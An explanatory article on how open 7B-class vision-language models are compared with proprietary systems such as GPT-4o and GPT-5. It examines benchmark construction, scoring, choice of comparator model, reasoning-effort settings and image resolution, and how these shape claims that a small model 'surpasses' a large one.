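# Benchmark comparisons between open 7B vision-language models and proprietary systems such as GPT-4o

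## What is claimed and how such a comparison is built

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. For example, it can answer a question about the tallest bar in a photographed chart. The best-known models belong to companies such as OpenAI and Google, which sell access to them. Since 2024, research groups and companies have also released much smaller models that anyone can download. Their developers publish tables of test scores comparing these models with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, or with its successors. Several developers conclude that the small model "surpasses" the large one, but the meaning of that claim depends on how the table was made.

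### The models

Nearly all the small models have the same three parts. A vision encoder cuts the picture into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers. A connector, also called a projector or merger, condenses these lists and converts them into a form the language model can read. The language model, the kind of network behind a text chatbot, takes in the picture and question together and writes the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In Qwen2.5-VL, a widely used open family from the Chinese company Alibaba, the squares are 14 by 14 pixels and the merger joins them in groups of four (Qwen Team, *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). A picture of 448 by 448 pixels therefore yields 1,024 squares and reaches the language model as 256 tokens. MiniCPM-V 4.5, an open model from the Chinese group OpenBMB, compresses the same picture into 64 tokens (Yu, Wang and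 colleagues, *MiniCPM-V 4.5*, 2025).

The "7B" in a model's name stands for seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The figure is rounded and usually counts only the language model. Yu and colleagues list full sizes of 8.3 billion for both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Xiaomi's MiMo-VL-7B, and 8.7 billion for their own "8B" model, MiniCPM-V 4.5. OpenBMB's download page describes that model as an eight-billion-parameter language model plus a 400-million-parameter image encoder. Models labeled 7B, 8B and 9B are therefore close in size, and "7B-class" is a fair name for all of them. At two bytes per parameter, 8.3 billion parameters take up about 17 gigabytes, which fits on a single graphics card.

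An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its training data may still be private. The Qwen Team used some proprietary data to train Qwen2.5-VL to locate objects, whereas the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, also publishes data and code for its Molmo models. A proprietary model is available only through its owner's product or programming interface (API), and outsiders generally do not know its size. *GPT-6 Astra vs Qwen3 VL 8B Instruct*, a comparison page from Roboflow, which sells computer-vision tools, lists the parameter count of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as "undisclosed". It lists prices per million input tokens of $10 for GPT-6 Astra and under 12 cents for the Qwen model, a difference of about 85 times.

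That ratio explains much of the interest in these comparisons. If a model that costs so little matches GPT-4o on some task, a hospital or a robotics team can run it on its own hardware and stop paying by the token. Another reason, which Ai2 gives in *Molmo learns to point and act* (2026), is that open releases give researchers "models they can inspect, adapt, reproduce, and build on", whatever the scores.

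### The claims since 2024

Early scores for open 7B models were low. *MMBench* (2023), which introduced one of the standard tests, reported 18.1% for the open InstructBLIP-7B and 72.1% for GPT-4V, the predecessor of GPT-4o.

By 25 September 2024, Ai2 had ranked two 7B models "comfortably between GPT-4V and GPT-4o" in *Molmo* (2024), both on eleven benchmarks and in votes by human judges. Ai2 was therefore claiming that the 7B models were worse than GPT-4o. Only its 72-billion-parameter model ranked first on the benchmarks.

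The Qwen Team was similarly careful early in 2025. It described its 72B model as comparable to GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but said only that the 7B and 3B models "outperform comparable competitors". In the release announcement, Qwen compared the 7B model with GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, and wrote that it "outperforms GPT-4o-mini in a number of tasks". The technical report also lists the 7B model's scores in the same tables as those of the full GPT-4o. The 7B model scores higher than GPT-4o on five of the ten tests described below: MathVista, MMBench (by a tenth of a point), ChartQA, DocVQA and OCRBench. A less cautious developer could have used these scores to claim that the 7B model surpasses GPT-4o on half of the benchmarks.

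Xiaomi's *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (June 2025) mainly compares MiMo-VL-7B with another small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and reports that MiMo-VL-7B does better on 35 of 40 tasks. The report compares it with proprietary models only in an in-house preference test, which it describes as showing the new model "performing competitively with proprietary models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet".

In September 2025, Yu and colleagues wrote that MiniCPM-V 4.5 "surpasses widely used proprietary models such as GPT-4o ...". Their evidence is an average over eight benchmarks from OpenCompass, an evaluation platform, on which their model scores 77.0 and GPT-4o-latest scores 75.4. MiniCPM-V 4.5 leads on five of the eight and trails on three, including MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, where it scores 67.7 against 72.9. OpenBMB has since repeated the claim for a nine-billion-parameter successor, which scores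 77.6 on the same average, according to OpenBMB's *MiniCPM-o 4.5* page.

Ai2's *Molmo 2* (11 December 2025) compared its models with newer rivals and made a weaker claim. Ai2 placed the 8B version "just behind" GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, but above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on an average of eleven image benchmarks.

OpenVLThinkerV2, an 8B model from the University of California, Los Angeles, followed in April 2026. In *OpenVLThinkerV2*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe its scores on two benchmarks as "surpassing GPT-4o by a significant margin" and say it also beats GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at document understanding and spatial reasoning.

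The most recent claim dates from 3 December 2026, when Ai2 released Molmo 3, a family of models that Wiggers (2026), in *Molmo 3*, describes as open in weights, data and code. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *8B模型，11项视觉能力超GPT-6 Astra，化身看猫神器* (2026) that the 8B version beats GPT-6 Astra on 11 of the 13 visual skills for which Ai2 published results, and runs on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Ai2 also built eleven new benchmarks for the release. The Japanese news digest らぼまる, in *Molmo 3、公開 深度・法線予測でGemini 4 Argonを上回る* (2026), quotes Ai2 as saying that "in our evaluations" Molmo 3 beats the closed models at judging how far away a point is and which way a surface faces.

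What developers claim is fairly closely tied to which proprietary model they compare against. They have claimed general superiority over GPT-4o, but only a lead in one category or skill, or a narrow loss, against models that were current at the time of release. This pattern is probably more informative than any single number in the series.

### Ten recurring benchmarks

Most of these claims rely on the same few tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers, often divided into parts called splits. The Qwen Team's tables list the split for most tests (MMMU "val", MathVista "mini", ChartQA "test"), but many later papers give only the benchmark's name. The counts below are approximate and refer to the split that developers usually report.

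| Benchmark | What a question asks | Questions | Usual marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | College-exam problems in some thirty subjects, with diagrams, tables or photographs | 900 | Mostly multiple choice; a program compares the chosen letter |
| MathVista | Mathematics about charts, figures and photographs | 1,000 | A language model pulls out the short answer, a program compares it |
| MathVision | Competition mathematics with a figure | 3,000 | A program compares the final answer |
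| MathVerse | Geometry and function problems, in versions that shift information from the text into the diagram | 2,500 | A language model pulls out the answer and judges it |
| MMStar | Mixed questions, selected so that the picture is needed | 1,500 | Multiple choice |
| MMBench | Everyday perception and simple reasoning | 3,000 | Multiple choice, repeated with the options in a different order; only consistent answers count |
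| ChartQA | Reading values from bar, line and pie charts | 2,500 | Numbers may be off by 5%; words must match |
| CharXiv | Charts from scientific papers; the harder "reasoning" questions are the ones usually quoted | 1,000 | A language model judges the answer |
| DocVQA | Finding a fact in a scanned document | 5,200 | Similarity of the two strings, with partial credit |
| OCRBench | Reading text in all sorts of images | 1,000 | One point if the reference text appears in the answer |

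Scales also differ. The Qwen Team reports its 7B model's OCRBench result as 864 out of 1,000, while Yu and colleagues report it as 86.4.

### From one question to a score

Suppose a chart benchmark contains a bar chart of rice exports in millions of tonnes and asks how much more Thailand exported than Vietnam. The reference answer is 2.1. (The example is invented, but the route is the usual one.)

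The evaluation harness, the software that runs the test, reads an image, a question and a reference answer from one line of the benchmark file. It puts the question into a prompt, often with an added instruction such as "answer with a single number", and passes the prompt and image to the model. An open model runs on the developer's own machine, where the model's code may first resize the image. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, rounds height and width to multiples of 28 pixels. For a proprietary model, the harness sends the prompt and image over the internet, and the owner's servers resize the image where the developer can't see it.

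The model returns free text. It might write that Thailand exported 8.2 million tonnes and Vietnam 6.0 million, a difference of 2.2 million tonnes. In the answer extraction step, a search rule or a second language model has to find "2.2" and ignore the 8.2 and the 6.0. The marking step then compares 2.2 with the reference answer, 2.1. Under a 5% tolerance, anything from 1.995 to 2.205 passes, so the answer earns a full mark although the model misread a bar. A simple numerical comparison would also mark "2,100,000 tonnes" wrong, although that answer is correct.

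Finally, the harness averages the marks. If question *i* earns a mark *m_i* of 0 or 1 and there are *n* questions, the accuracy is (m_1 + … + m_n)/*n*. One question on MMMU is therefore worth about 0.11 percentage points. Authors often average again across benchmarks, usually giving each benchmark equal weight regardless of how many questions it has. Hu and colleagues give OpenVLThinkerV2 a score of 77.9 for general visual questions, the plain mean of 71.6 on MMMU, 88.2 on MMBench and 73.8 on MMStar.

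This produces one cell of the table. The developers still need a column for the proprietary model, and they can run that model through the same harness or take the figures from someone else's paper. Ai2 reported that for the first Molmo it used the model owner's published score where one existed, then looked to other technical reports and public leaderboards, and computed the score itself only if it found none. It also warned that one model's score on one benchmark can vary by as much as ten percentage points depending on the details of the evaluation.

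Published scores for the same model can differ between sources. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 41.0 on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, on Qwen's download page, but 38.3 in the same team's technical report. GPT-4o scores 50.2 on the small split of MathVerse in the Qwen report and 40.6 in the table of Yu and colleagues, a gap larger than the lead many small models claim. The two GPT-4o figures come from different dated versions, and the later version has the lower score. The model seems unlikely to have become that much worse at geometry in six months, so the prompts or the marking probably account for most of the difference, though neither paper contains enough detail to confirm this.

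### The running example: OpenVLThinkerV2

OpenVLThinkerV2 is a good example because its table is typical and its claim is bold. Hu and colleagues started with Qwen3-VL-Instruct-8B, an open model Alibaba released in 2025, and trained it further for about three days by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

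The standard training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to one question. Each answer *i* gets a reward *R_i* and an "advantage", (*R_i* − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less. According to Hu and colleagues, when one model trains on many kinds of task at once, one kind of reward can dominate another. For example, a mathematics answer earns 0 or 1, while a box drawn around an object earns a fraction that depends on its overlap with the correct box.

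G²RPO uses ranks instead. It sorts the *N* rewards from one task from lowest to highest, assigns rank *r* the value *p* = (*r* − 0.5)/*N*, and converts *p* into the corresponding point of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Tied rewards share the average of their points. With eight answers of which two are right, GRPO assigns about +1.73 to each right answer and −0.58 to each wrong one, while G²RPO assigns about +1.21 and −0.40. Two other mechanisms control the length of the answers (long for mathematics, short for reading text) and keep the randomness of the model's word choice within bounds.

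All of this rewards checkable answers to questions about pictures, which the benchmarks also test. This is a sensible way to build a useful model, but it means the scores measure what the training optimised.

Hu and colleagues tested OpenVLThinkerV2 on 18 benchmarks in six categories: general visual questions, mathematics, charts, documents, spatial reasoning and grounding (marking where in an image a described object is). They give GPT-4o scores only for the nine benchmarks in the first three categories, and OpenVLThinkerV2 scores higher on all nine. Its lead is 24.6 points on MathVerse (65.8 against 41.2), 23.0 on MathVision and 15.7 on MathVista, but 0.7 on ChartQA. The claim of "a significant margin" covers MathVista and MMMU. On MMMU the lead is 0.9 points (71.6 against 70.7), or about eight questions if the scores come from the usual 900.

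The abstract goes further, claiming "superior performance over strong open-source and leading proprietary frontier models" without naming a benchmark. In the paper's own table, Gemini 2.5 Pro is ahead on eight of the nine benchmarks with a GPT-4o score.

### Four things "surpasses GPT-4o" can mean

The weakest form of the claim is that the table lists a higher score for the small model than for the proprietary one. This is true of OpenVLThinkerV2 in all nine comparisons and takes a minute to check, but it doesn't establish where the scores came from.

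In a stronger sense, the claim means higher accuracy on a particular benchmark under equal conditions. Both models must have answered the same questions, with prompts and image sizes that suit each of them, and been marked by the same procedure. The lead must also be too large to come from a lucky selection of questions. A lead of 0.9 points on MMMU needs strong evidence that it isn't luck. The MathVista lead, 157 questions out of 1,000, is far too large to be luck, but it may still depend on differences in questions, prompts, image sizes or marking. Hu and colleagues report 63.8 for GPT-4o, while Yu and colleagues report 71.6 for GPT-4o-latest, which would halve the lead.

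Some readers will take the claim to be about ability, such as the small model being better at mathematics with figures or at reading documents. The scores support that reading only if the benchmark represents the whole category and the model did not score well by seeing the questions in training or guessing from the text without the picture. Agreement among several benchmarks helps. OpenVLThinkerV2's leads of 15.7, 23.0 and 24.6 points on three mathematics benchmarks are better evidence than its leads of 0.9, 3.9 and 8.7 on the three general ones. Averages can also hide weaknesses in particular skills. In the *MMBench* paper, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max beat GPT-4V overall, 73.6% to 72.1%, but lost to it on logical reasoning, 55.4% to 60.9%.

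The strongest version of the claim is that the small model is better for general use. People ask vision-language models to explain a rash, rewrite a letter, follow five instructions at once or keep track of a long conversation, and none of the 18 benchmarks covers much of that. Ai2 noted in 2024, against its own interest, that benchmark answers are often short and in a style that works poorly elsewhere, so it collected human votes.

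Developers rarely say which of these they mean, and they tend to move from narrow results to broader claims. Yu and colleagues conclude from an average over eight tests that their model surpasses GPT-4o-latest "for vision-language capabilities". The headline in 智东西 likewise presents eleven sets of test results as eleven "visual abilities" in which an 8B model beats GPT-6 Astra.

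## Which proprietary model is in the table

Hu and colleagues say OpenVLThinkerV2 surpasses four proprietary models, but they compare it with different models for different kinds of question. They use GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro for general, mathematical and chart questions, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for documents and spatial reasoning, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, for grounding.

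The results depend on which proprietary model is used for comparison. OpenVLThinkerV2 beats GPT-4o on all nine benchmarks in the first group but loses to Gemini 2.5 Pro on eight of them, winning only on ChartQA (87.4 to 83.3). On the six document and spatial benchmarks, it beats both proprietary models it is compared with. Its smallest lead is 0.2 points over GPT-5 on EmbSpatial, which tests where objects are in relation to one another. Its largest is 20.8 points over GPT-5 on RefSpatial, which tests whether a model can point to a place from a description. The table includes GPT-5 only in the document and spatial categories.

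Hu and colleagues don't explain the change. They may have followed custom, since papers on document reading and papers on spatial reasoning tend to compare against different models. Their first table includes Gemini 2.5 Pro's winning scores, which suggests they weren't trying to hide a stronger rival. Even so, their list of contributions describes their model as "consistently outperforming leading proprietary frontier models".

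Using an older proprietary model for comparison probably made no difference to the grounding result. OpenVLThinkerV2 averages 90.7 on the three RefCOCO grounding tests, and Gemini 1.5 Pro averages 70.3. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports RefCOCO scores of 74.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66.8 for GPT-5, so OpenVLThinkerV2 would still lead Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 16 points.

### Adding GPT-5 to the first table

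The same Qwen report contains GPT-5 scores for all nine benchmarks in the first group. Hu and colleagues could easily have included these missing scores. They cite the report for the open base model they trained further, and the six GPT-5 scores they print for documents and spatial reasoning match its figures exactly.

In the table below, the first three columns of scores come from Hu and colleagues and the last two from the Qwen Team. The Qwen Team ran GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, its smallest version, at high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. AI2D consists of questions about school science diagrams.

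| Benchmark | OpenVLThinkerV2 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 71.6 | 70.7 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 75.8 |
| MMBench | 88.2 | 84.3 | 90.1 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| MMStar | 73.8 | 65.1 | 77.5 | 76.4 | 68.6 |
| MathVista | 79.5 | 63.8 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 71.5 |
| MathVerse | 65.8 | 41.2 | 82.9 | 84.1 | 74.2 |
| MathVision | 53.4 | 30.4 | 73.3 | 70.9 | 62.2 |
| AI2D | 87.5 | 84.9 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 81.9 |
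| ChartQA | 87.4 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| CharXiv (reasoning) | 53.0 | 47.1 | 67.9 | 81.1 | 50.1 |
| Benchmarks on which OpenVLThinkerV2 leads | | 9 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Compared with GPT-5, the open model wins on two of the nine benchmarks instead of all nine. One of those two wins is doubtful, because GPT-5's ChartQA score of 59.7 is so far below GPT-4o's that the way answers were marked is a more likely cause than poor chart reading.

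These scores come from different runs by different teams, so small gaps mean little. *InternVL3.5* (2025), the report on an open model family of that name, also gives GPT-5 scores for seven of the nine benchmarks. Six are within three points of the Qwen Team's. On MMBench, its score is 88.6, compared with the Qwen Team's 83.8. With the higher score, GPT-5 would beat OpenVLThinkerV2 by 0.4 points instead of losing to it.

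At high effort, GPT-5 is clearly ahead on four benchmarks, by 12.6 points on MMMU, 17.5 on MathVision, 18.3 on MathVerse and 28.1 on CharXiv. These leads are much larger than these differences between runs. GPT-5 is roughly level on another four benchmarks, where it leads by about two points on MathVista, AI2D and MMStar and trails on MMBench, because those gaps are not much larger than the differences between runs. At its minimal setting, GPT-5 would be ahead on only MMMU and CharXiv, according to the Qwen Team's figures.

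### How old the comparator is

GPT-4o was four months old and OpenAI's best model for images when Ai2 placed its 7B Molmo models below it in September 2024. It was 23 months old when Hu and colleagues published in April 2026. The table below lists the OpenAI models in each comparison since August 2025 beside the newest generation OpenAI had released by the time of that comparison. The dates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 come from the snapshots (fixed, dated versions of a model) that OpenAI lists on its page of planned shutdowns. In its *Changelog* for 24 November 2026, OpenAI recommends the GPT-6.2 family.

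| Open model | Date | OpenAI models in the comparison | Newest OpenAI generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | September 2025 | GPT-4o-latest | GPT-5 |
| SAIL-VL2-8B | September 2025 | GPT-4o-latest, GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | November 2025 | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5.1 |
| Molmo 2 8B | December 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.2 |
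| OpenVLThinkerV2 | April 2026 | GPT-4o, GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 |
| Molmo 3 8B | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 |

Being one generation behind is hard to avoid, because a team needs time to run tests and write them up. GPT-5.1 was about two weeks old when the Qwen3-VL report appeared, and GPT-5.2 came out in the same month as Molmo 2. The InternVL3.5 team, though, had GPT-5 in its tables the month GPT-5 was released.

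A month later, the *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025), by ByteDance's Douyin SAIL Team and the LV-NUS Lab, called GPT-4o-latest "top-tier". The report's 8B reasoning model averages 54.4 on six tests of mathematics and logic, close to GPT-4o-latest's 54.8. Both are well below GPT-5, which averages about 73 on the same tests, based on the scores in *InternVL3.5*.

The Google models in OpenVLThinkerV2's tables were also out of date by April 2026, since Gemini 3 Pro had succeeded Gemini 2.5 Pro in November 2025. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February and even GPT-5.1 on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The newest proprietary model in the tables is GPT-5, so calling the group "frontier" overstates how current it is.

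### Full model, mini or nano

Companies sell several tiers under one name, and GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano differ greatly in price and ability. The Qwen Team matched its comparators to the size of its own models. It compared its 235-billion-parameter flagship with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, its models of about 30 billion parameters with GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its 2B, 4B and 8B models with GPT-5 nano alone. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scores higher than GPT-5 nano on eight of the nine benchmarks above and lower on MMMU, 74.1 to 75.8. For a buyer choosing between two cheap models, this comparison is more useful than one with GPT-4o, even if the result sounds less impressive.

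OpenVLThinkerV2 leads GPT-5 nano on six of the nine benchmarks, GPT-5 mini on three and GPT-5 on two, with all three GPT-5 models at high effort.

*InternVL3.5* reports a similar spread within a single table. InternVL3.5-8B averages 60.3 on seven tests of reasoning and mathematics, above Claude 3.7 Sonnet (53.9) and Gemini 2.0 Pro (58.5). It is a little below GPT-5 nano (62.4), OpenAI's smallest model, and far below Gemini 2.5 Pro (72.8) and GPT-5 (74.1). Whether it appears ahead of or behind proprietary models therefore depends on which ones are chosen for comparison.

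Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) properly identifies the proprietary models it uses for comparison. It compares Phi-4-multimodal, an open model with 5.6 billion parameters, with two OpenAI models, and a footnote gives their exact versions: GPT-4o of 20 November 2024 and GPT-4o mini of 18 July 2024. Microsoft ran most of the fifteen benchmarks itself in one pipeline. Phi-4-multimodal averages 72.0, well above GPT-4o mini's 63.8 and just below GPT-4o's 72.4. When a table lists only "GPT-4o", readers have to guess the version, and a careless reader may not notice a "mini" in the name.

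Tiers also shift over time. For its retiring models, OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-5 with GPT-6.1 Sol, and replacing GPT-4o with GPT-6 Luna, the same model it recommends for users of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano. OpenAI's bottom tier therefore now fills the role that GPT-4o filled in 2024.

That tier is still ahead of open 8B models on at least one recent test. *OmniCompass*, a video benchmark from October 2026, gives GPT-5.6 Luna an overall score of 34.2 and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the base model of OpenVLThinkerV2, 26.1. GPT-6 Astra scores 39.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 42.8. These scores cover only video and don't carry over to reading documents, where small open models do best.

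### Whether small beats large

Outsiders can't verify that "a 7B model surpasses GPT-4o" means a small model beat a large one, though many readers will take it that way. The main table in *InternVL3.5* lists a size for every open model but a dash for GPT-5, and Microsoft also prints a dash for GPT-4o. GPT-4o very probably has far more than eight billion parameters, but nobody outside OpenAI can say with any confidence whether a mini or nano model does.

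Model size has also become ambiguous because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-VL's flagship has 235 billion parameters and activates 22 billion at a time. SAIL-VL2 includes a model with 31.1 billion parameters that activates about three billion, so it takes up more memory than the 8B SAIL-VL2 model but needs less computation per token. If GPT-5 nano has a similar design, an 8B model that uses all its parameters for every token could need more computation than GPT-5 nano.

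Comparisons among open models, whose sizes are public, give good evidence that small models can beat large ones. On the seven tests in *InternVL3.5*, the 8B model scores 60.3, against 52.8 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 54.6 for InternVL3-78B. Xiaomi's MiMo-VL, which is of similar size to the 8B model, averages 64.8, about the same as the 64.4 of Step3, which has 321 billion parameters and activates 38 billion. Newer training methods explain some of this, since the 72B and 78B models belong to an earlier generation. But these results are still better evidence that good training can make up for size than any comparison with GPT-4o.

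### The case for keeping GPT-4o

Developers who still use GPT-4o have reasons for it, and some are better than others.

Almost every paper on vision-language models since mid-2024 has a column for GPT-4o, and researchers have a feel for what it can and can't do. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day and that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2. GPT-4o is still useful as a fixed reference point, however. If a 7B-class model matches it in 2026, one graphics card can deliver something close to what only OpenAI could offer two years earlier, at least on the skills tested. "Reaches the level of GPT-4o from 2024" would describe that achievement accurately, but "surpasses GPT-4o" without the date sounds like a claim about the present.

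Continuity with earlier tables is a weak argument for using GPT-4o, because its reported score varies. For MathVista, Hu and Yu and their colleagues report 63.8 and 71.6, while Microsoft's table gives 56.1. OpenVLThinkerV2's lead there is therefore anywhere from 8 to 23 points, depending on which score is used. Some of the scores are also becoming impossible to check. OpenAI told developers that access to the "latest" version would end on 16 February 2026, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. The remaining GPT-4o snapshots are due to shut down on 14 January 2027, though OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. GPT-5 is due to shut down even earlier, on 11 December 2026, so switching to it wouldn't have solved this.

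An open model makes a better baseline than a proprietary one because anyone who has downloaded it can run it again in ten years. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) includes no proprietary model in its main table for images and recorded video. It compares against Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B and Google's Gemma-4-12B, all open and of roughly similar size.

Cost is a fair concern for a university group, but a small one for most of these tests. Roboflow lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens, so sending MMMU's 900 questions would cost about $18 if each took 2,000 tokens. The model's written reasoning would add to the cost, perhaps several times over. Hu and colleagues trained on Amazon's Trainium machines for about three days, so they could probably afford a few hundred dollars of testing. They didn't need to pay for the GPT-5 scores in the first table, because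 the Qwen Team had already published them.

The best argument for comparing small models with GPT-4o is that it answers more or less directly, as do some small models, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GPT-5 at high effort and Gemini 2.5 Pro first work through a problem at length, which helps most in mathematics. In Microsoft's tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averages 73.3 and GPT-4o averages 72.4. This result is more credible because Microsoft had no stake in Qwen's success.

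This argument doesn't apply to OpenVLThinkerV2. Hu and colleagues call it a "multimodal reasoning model" in their title and reward it in training for long chains of reasoning on complex questions. Its largest leads over GPT-4o are on math benchmarks, where long reasoning helps most. These include MathVerse and MathVision, where it trails GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 17 to 20 points.

GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, was a newer choice than GPT-4o among models that answer without a long reasoning phase. SAIL-VL2's developers tested the ordinary version of their 8B model against it in the same harness. The 8B model averaged higher on eight general benchmarks, 75.1 to 71.6. GPT-4.1 averaged higher on seven tests of mathematics and reasoning, 44.6 to 37.1, and on four tests with several images or video, 63.3 to 58.1.

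## How the proprietary model was run

GPT-5 scores either 81.3 or 50.9 on MathVista, depending on one setting. The Qwen Team measured both scores for the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, which gives 77.2 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the open model that Hu and colleagues trained further. The 8B model therefore scores either 4 points below GPT-5 or 26 points above it, and a table that lists only "GPT-5" doesn't show which setting was used.

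### Reasoning effort

Callers can set GPT-5's reasoning effort to minimal, low, medium or high (the default is medium), but they never see its reasoning text. The Qwen Team ran GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano at both minimal and high effort.

| Benchmark | GPT-5, high | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5 nano, high | GPT-5 nano, minimal | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 81.3 | 50.9 | 71.5 | 40.9 | 77.2 |
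| MathVerse | 84.1 | 43.0 | 74.2 | 27.0 | 62.1 |
| MathVision | 70.9 | 45.8 | 62.2 | 33.2 | 53.9 |
| MMMU | 84.2 | 74.4 | 75.8 | 57.6 | 69.6 |
| MMStar | 76.4 | 65.2 | 68.6 | 41.3 | 70.9 |
| MMBench | 83.8 | 81.3 | 78.4 | 50.8 | 84.5 |
| CharXiv (reasoning) | 81.1 | 57.8 | 50.1 | 31.7 | 46.4 |
| DocVQA | 91.5 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 78.3 | 96.1 |
| ChartQA | 59.7 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 48.6 | 89.6 |

The 8B model beats GPT-5 on three of the nine benchmarks when GPT-5 runs at high effort, and on seven when it runs at minimal effort. The four additional wins are on the three mathematics tests and MMStar. Effort makes little difference to GPT-5's scores on tests that mostly involve reading, such as DocVQA and ChartQA. On MathVista, GPT-5 at minimal effort scores well below the 63.8 that Hu and colleagues give for GPT-4o, so an evaluator who overlooked the effort setting could conclude that OpenAI's models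 got worse at mathematics between 2024 and 2025.

Other companies' models are less sensitive to the reasoning setting. On MathVista, Claude Opus 4.1 scores 75.5 with reasoning on and 74.5 with it off, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 82.7 normally and 77.7 with reasoning limited to 128 tokens. More reasoning can also make results worse. On the English part of OmniDocBench, which measures document transcription errors, GPT-5's error is 0.356 at high effort and 0.174 at minimal effort.

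Qwen3-VL comes in "thinking" and "instruct" versions, and the Qwen Team sensibly ranks reasoning and non-reasoning models separately. The thinking version of the 8B model scores 81.4 on MathVista, practically the same as GPT-5 at high effort. GPT-5 at minimal effort is a reasonable comparison for a buyer who needs quick, cheap answers from either model. High effort is the right comparison for OpenVLThinkerV2, which is a reasoning model.

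### Other settings

Evaluators also limit how much the model may write. GPT-4o can write up to 16,384 output tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page, but a harness can impose a much lower cap. GPT-5's hidden reasoning counts towards the cap, so a low cap can cut the model off before it has written any answer, and the harness then marks the question wrong.

Some published scores seem to reflect a problem of this sort. *Guided Verifier* (2026), a paper on training open models with a second model that checks their reasoning, reports MathVerse scores of 50.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 48.9 for GPT-4o. The Qwen Team reports 82.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the small split of the same benchmark. A tight output limit, a small reasoning budget or a different scoring method could explain the 32-point gap between the two Gemini scores.

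Evaluators can reduce the randomness with which GPT-4o picks its next word (its sampling), but GPT-5 doesn't accept the usual setting for this, so they have to use whatever level OpenAI has chosen.

Image detail probably matters more for documents. OpenAI lets the caller choose low or high detail for GPT-4o. At low detail, the model gets a small version of the picture that uses 85 tokens whatever its original size. At high detail, OpenAI's servers shrink the picture to fit within a 2,048-pixel square, shrink it again until the shorter side is 768 pixels, and cut the result into 512-by-512-pixel tiles. Each tile uses 170 tokens, plus a fixed 85 for the whole picture.

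GPT-4o shrinks a scanned letter-size page from 1,700 by 2,200 pixels to 768 by 994, which reduces each line of print to less than half its original height. The resized page fills four tiles and uses 765 tokens. Qwen2.5-VL, which uses one token for each 28 by 28 pixels, can process the same page at full size with about 4,800 tokens. This difference in resolution may explain part of the lead that small open models hold in document reading. A caller can partly avoid the loss of resolution by cutting a page into strips and sending each one separately.

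In its video comparisons, the Qwen Team allowed its own models up to 2,048 frames per video. Because of resource and API limits, it gave Claude Opus 4.1 only 100 frames, GPT-5 256 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 512. The team wrote that the comparison "cannot guarantee full fairness".

The caller of a proprietary model can't control the instructions its owner places ahead of the prompt, and usually can't see them. The caller also can't prevent refusals. OpenAI's models usually decline to name a real person from a photograph, and MMBench includes questions about celebrities. GPT-4o can lose marks on these questions because of OpenAI's policy, while an open model that hasn't been trained to refuse them will answer. This would affect only a small part of the test, but OpenVLThinkerV2 leads GPT-4o on MMBench by only 3.9 points.

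### Snapshots and moving names

OpenAI lists three dated snapshots of GPT-4o, from 13 May, 6 August and 20 November 2024. Requesting a snapshot by date always returns the same model, while requesting plain "gpt-4o" returns whichever snapshot OpenAI has assigned to that name, most recently the August one. The name is three months older than the August snapshot, so OpenAI must have switched it. When a user asked on OpenAI's developer forum where to find the date of the switch, in *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, one reply offered a list of which name points to which snapshot, without dates.

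In a paper from late 2024, "GPT-4o" could mean the May or the August version, and the researchers may not know which one they tested.

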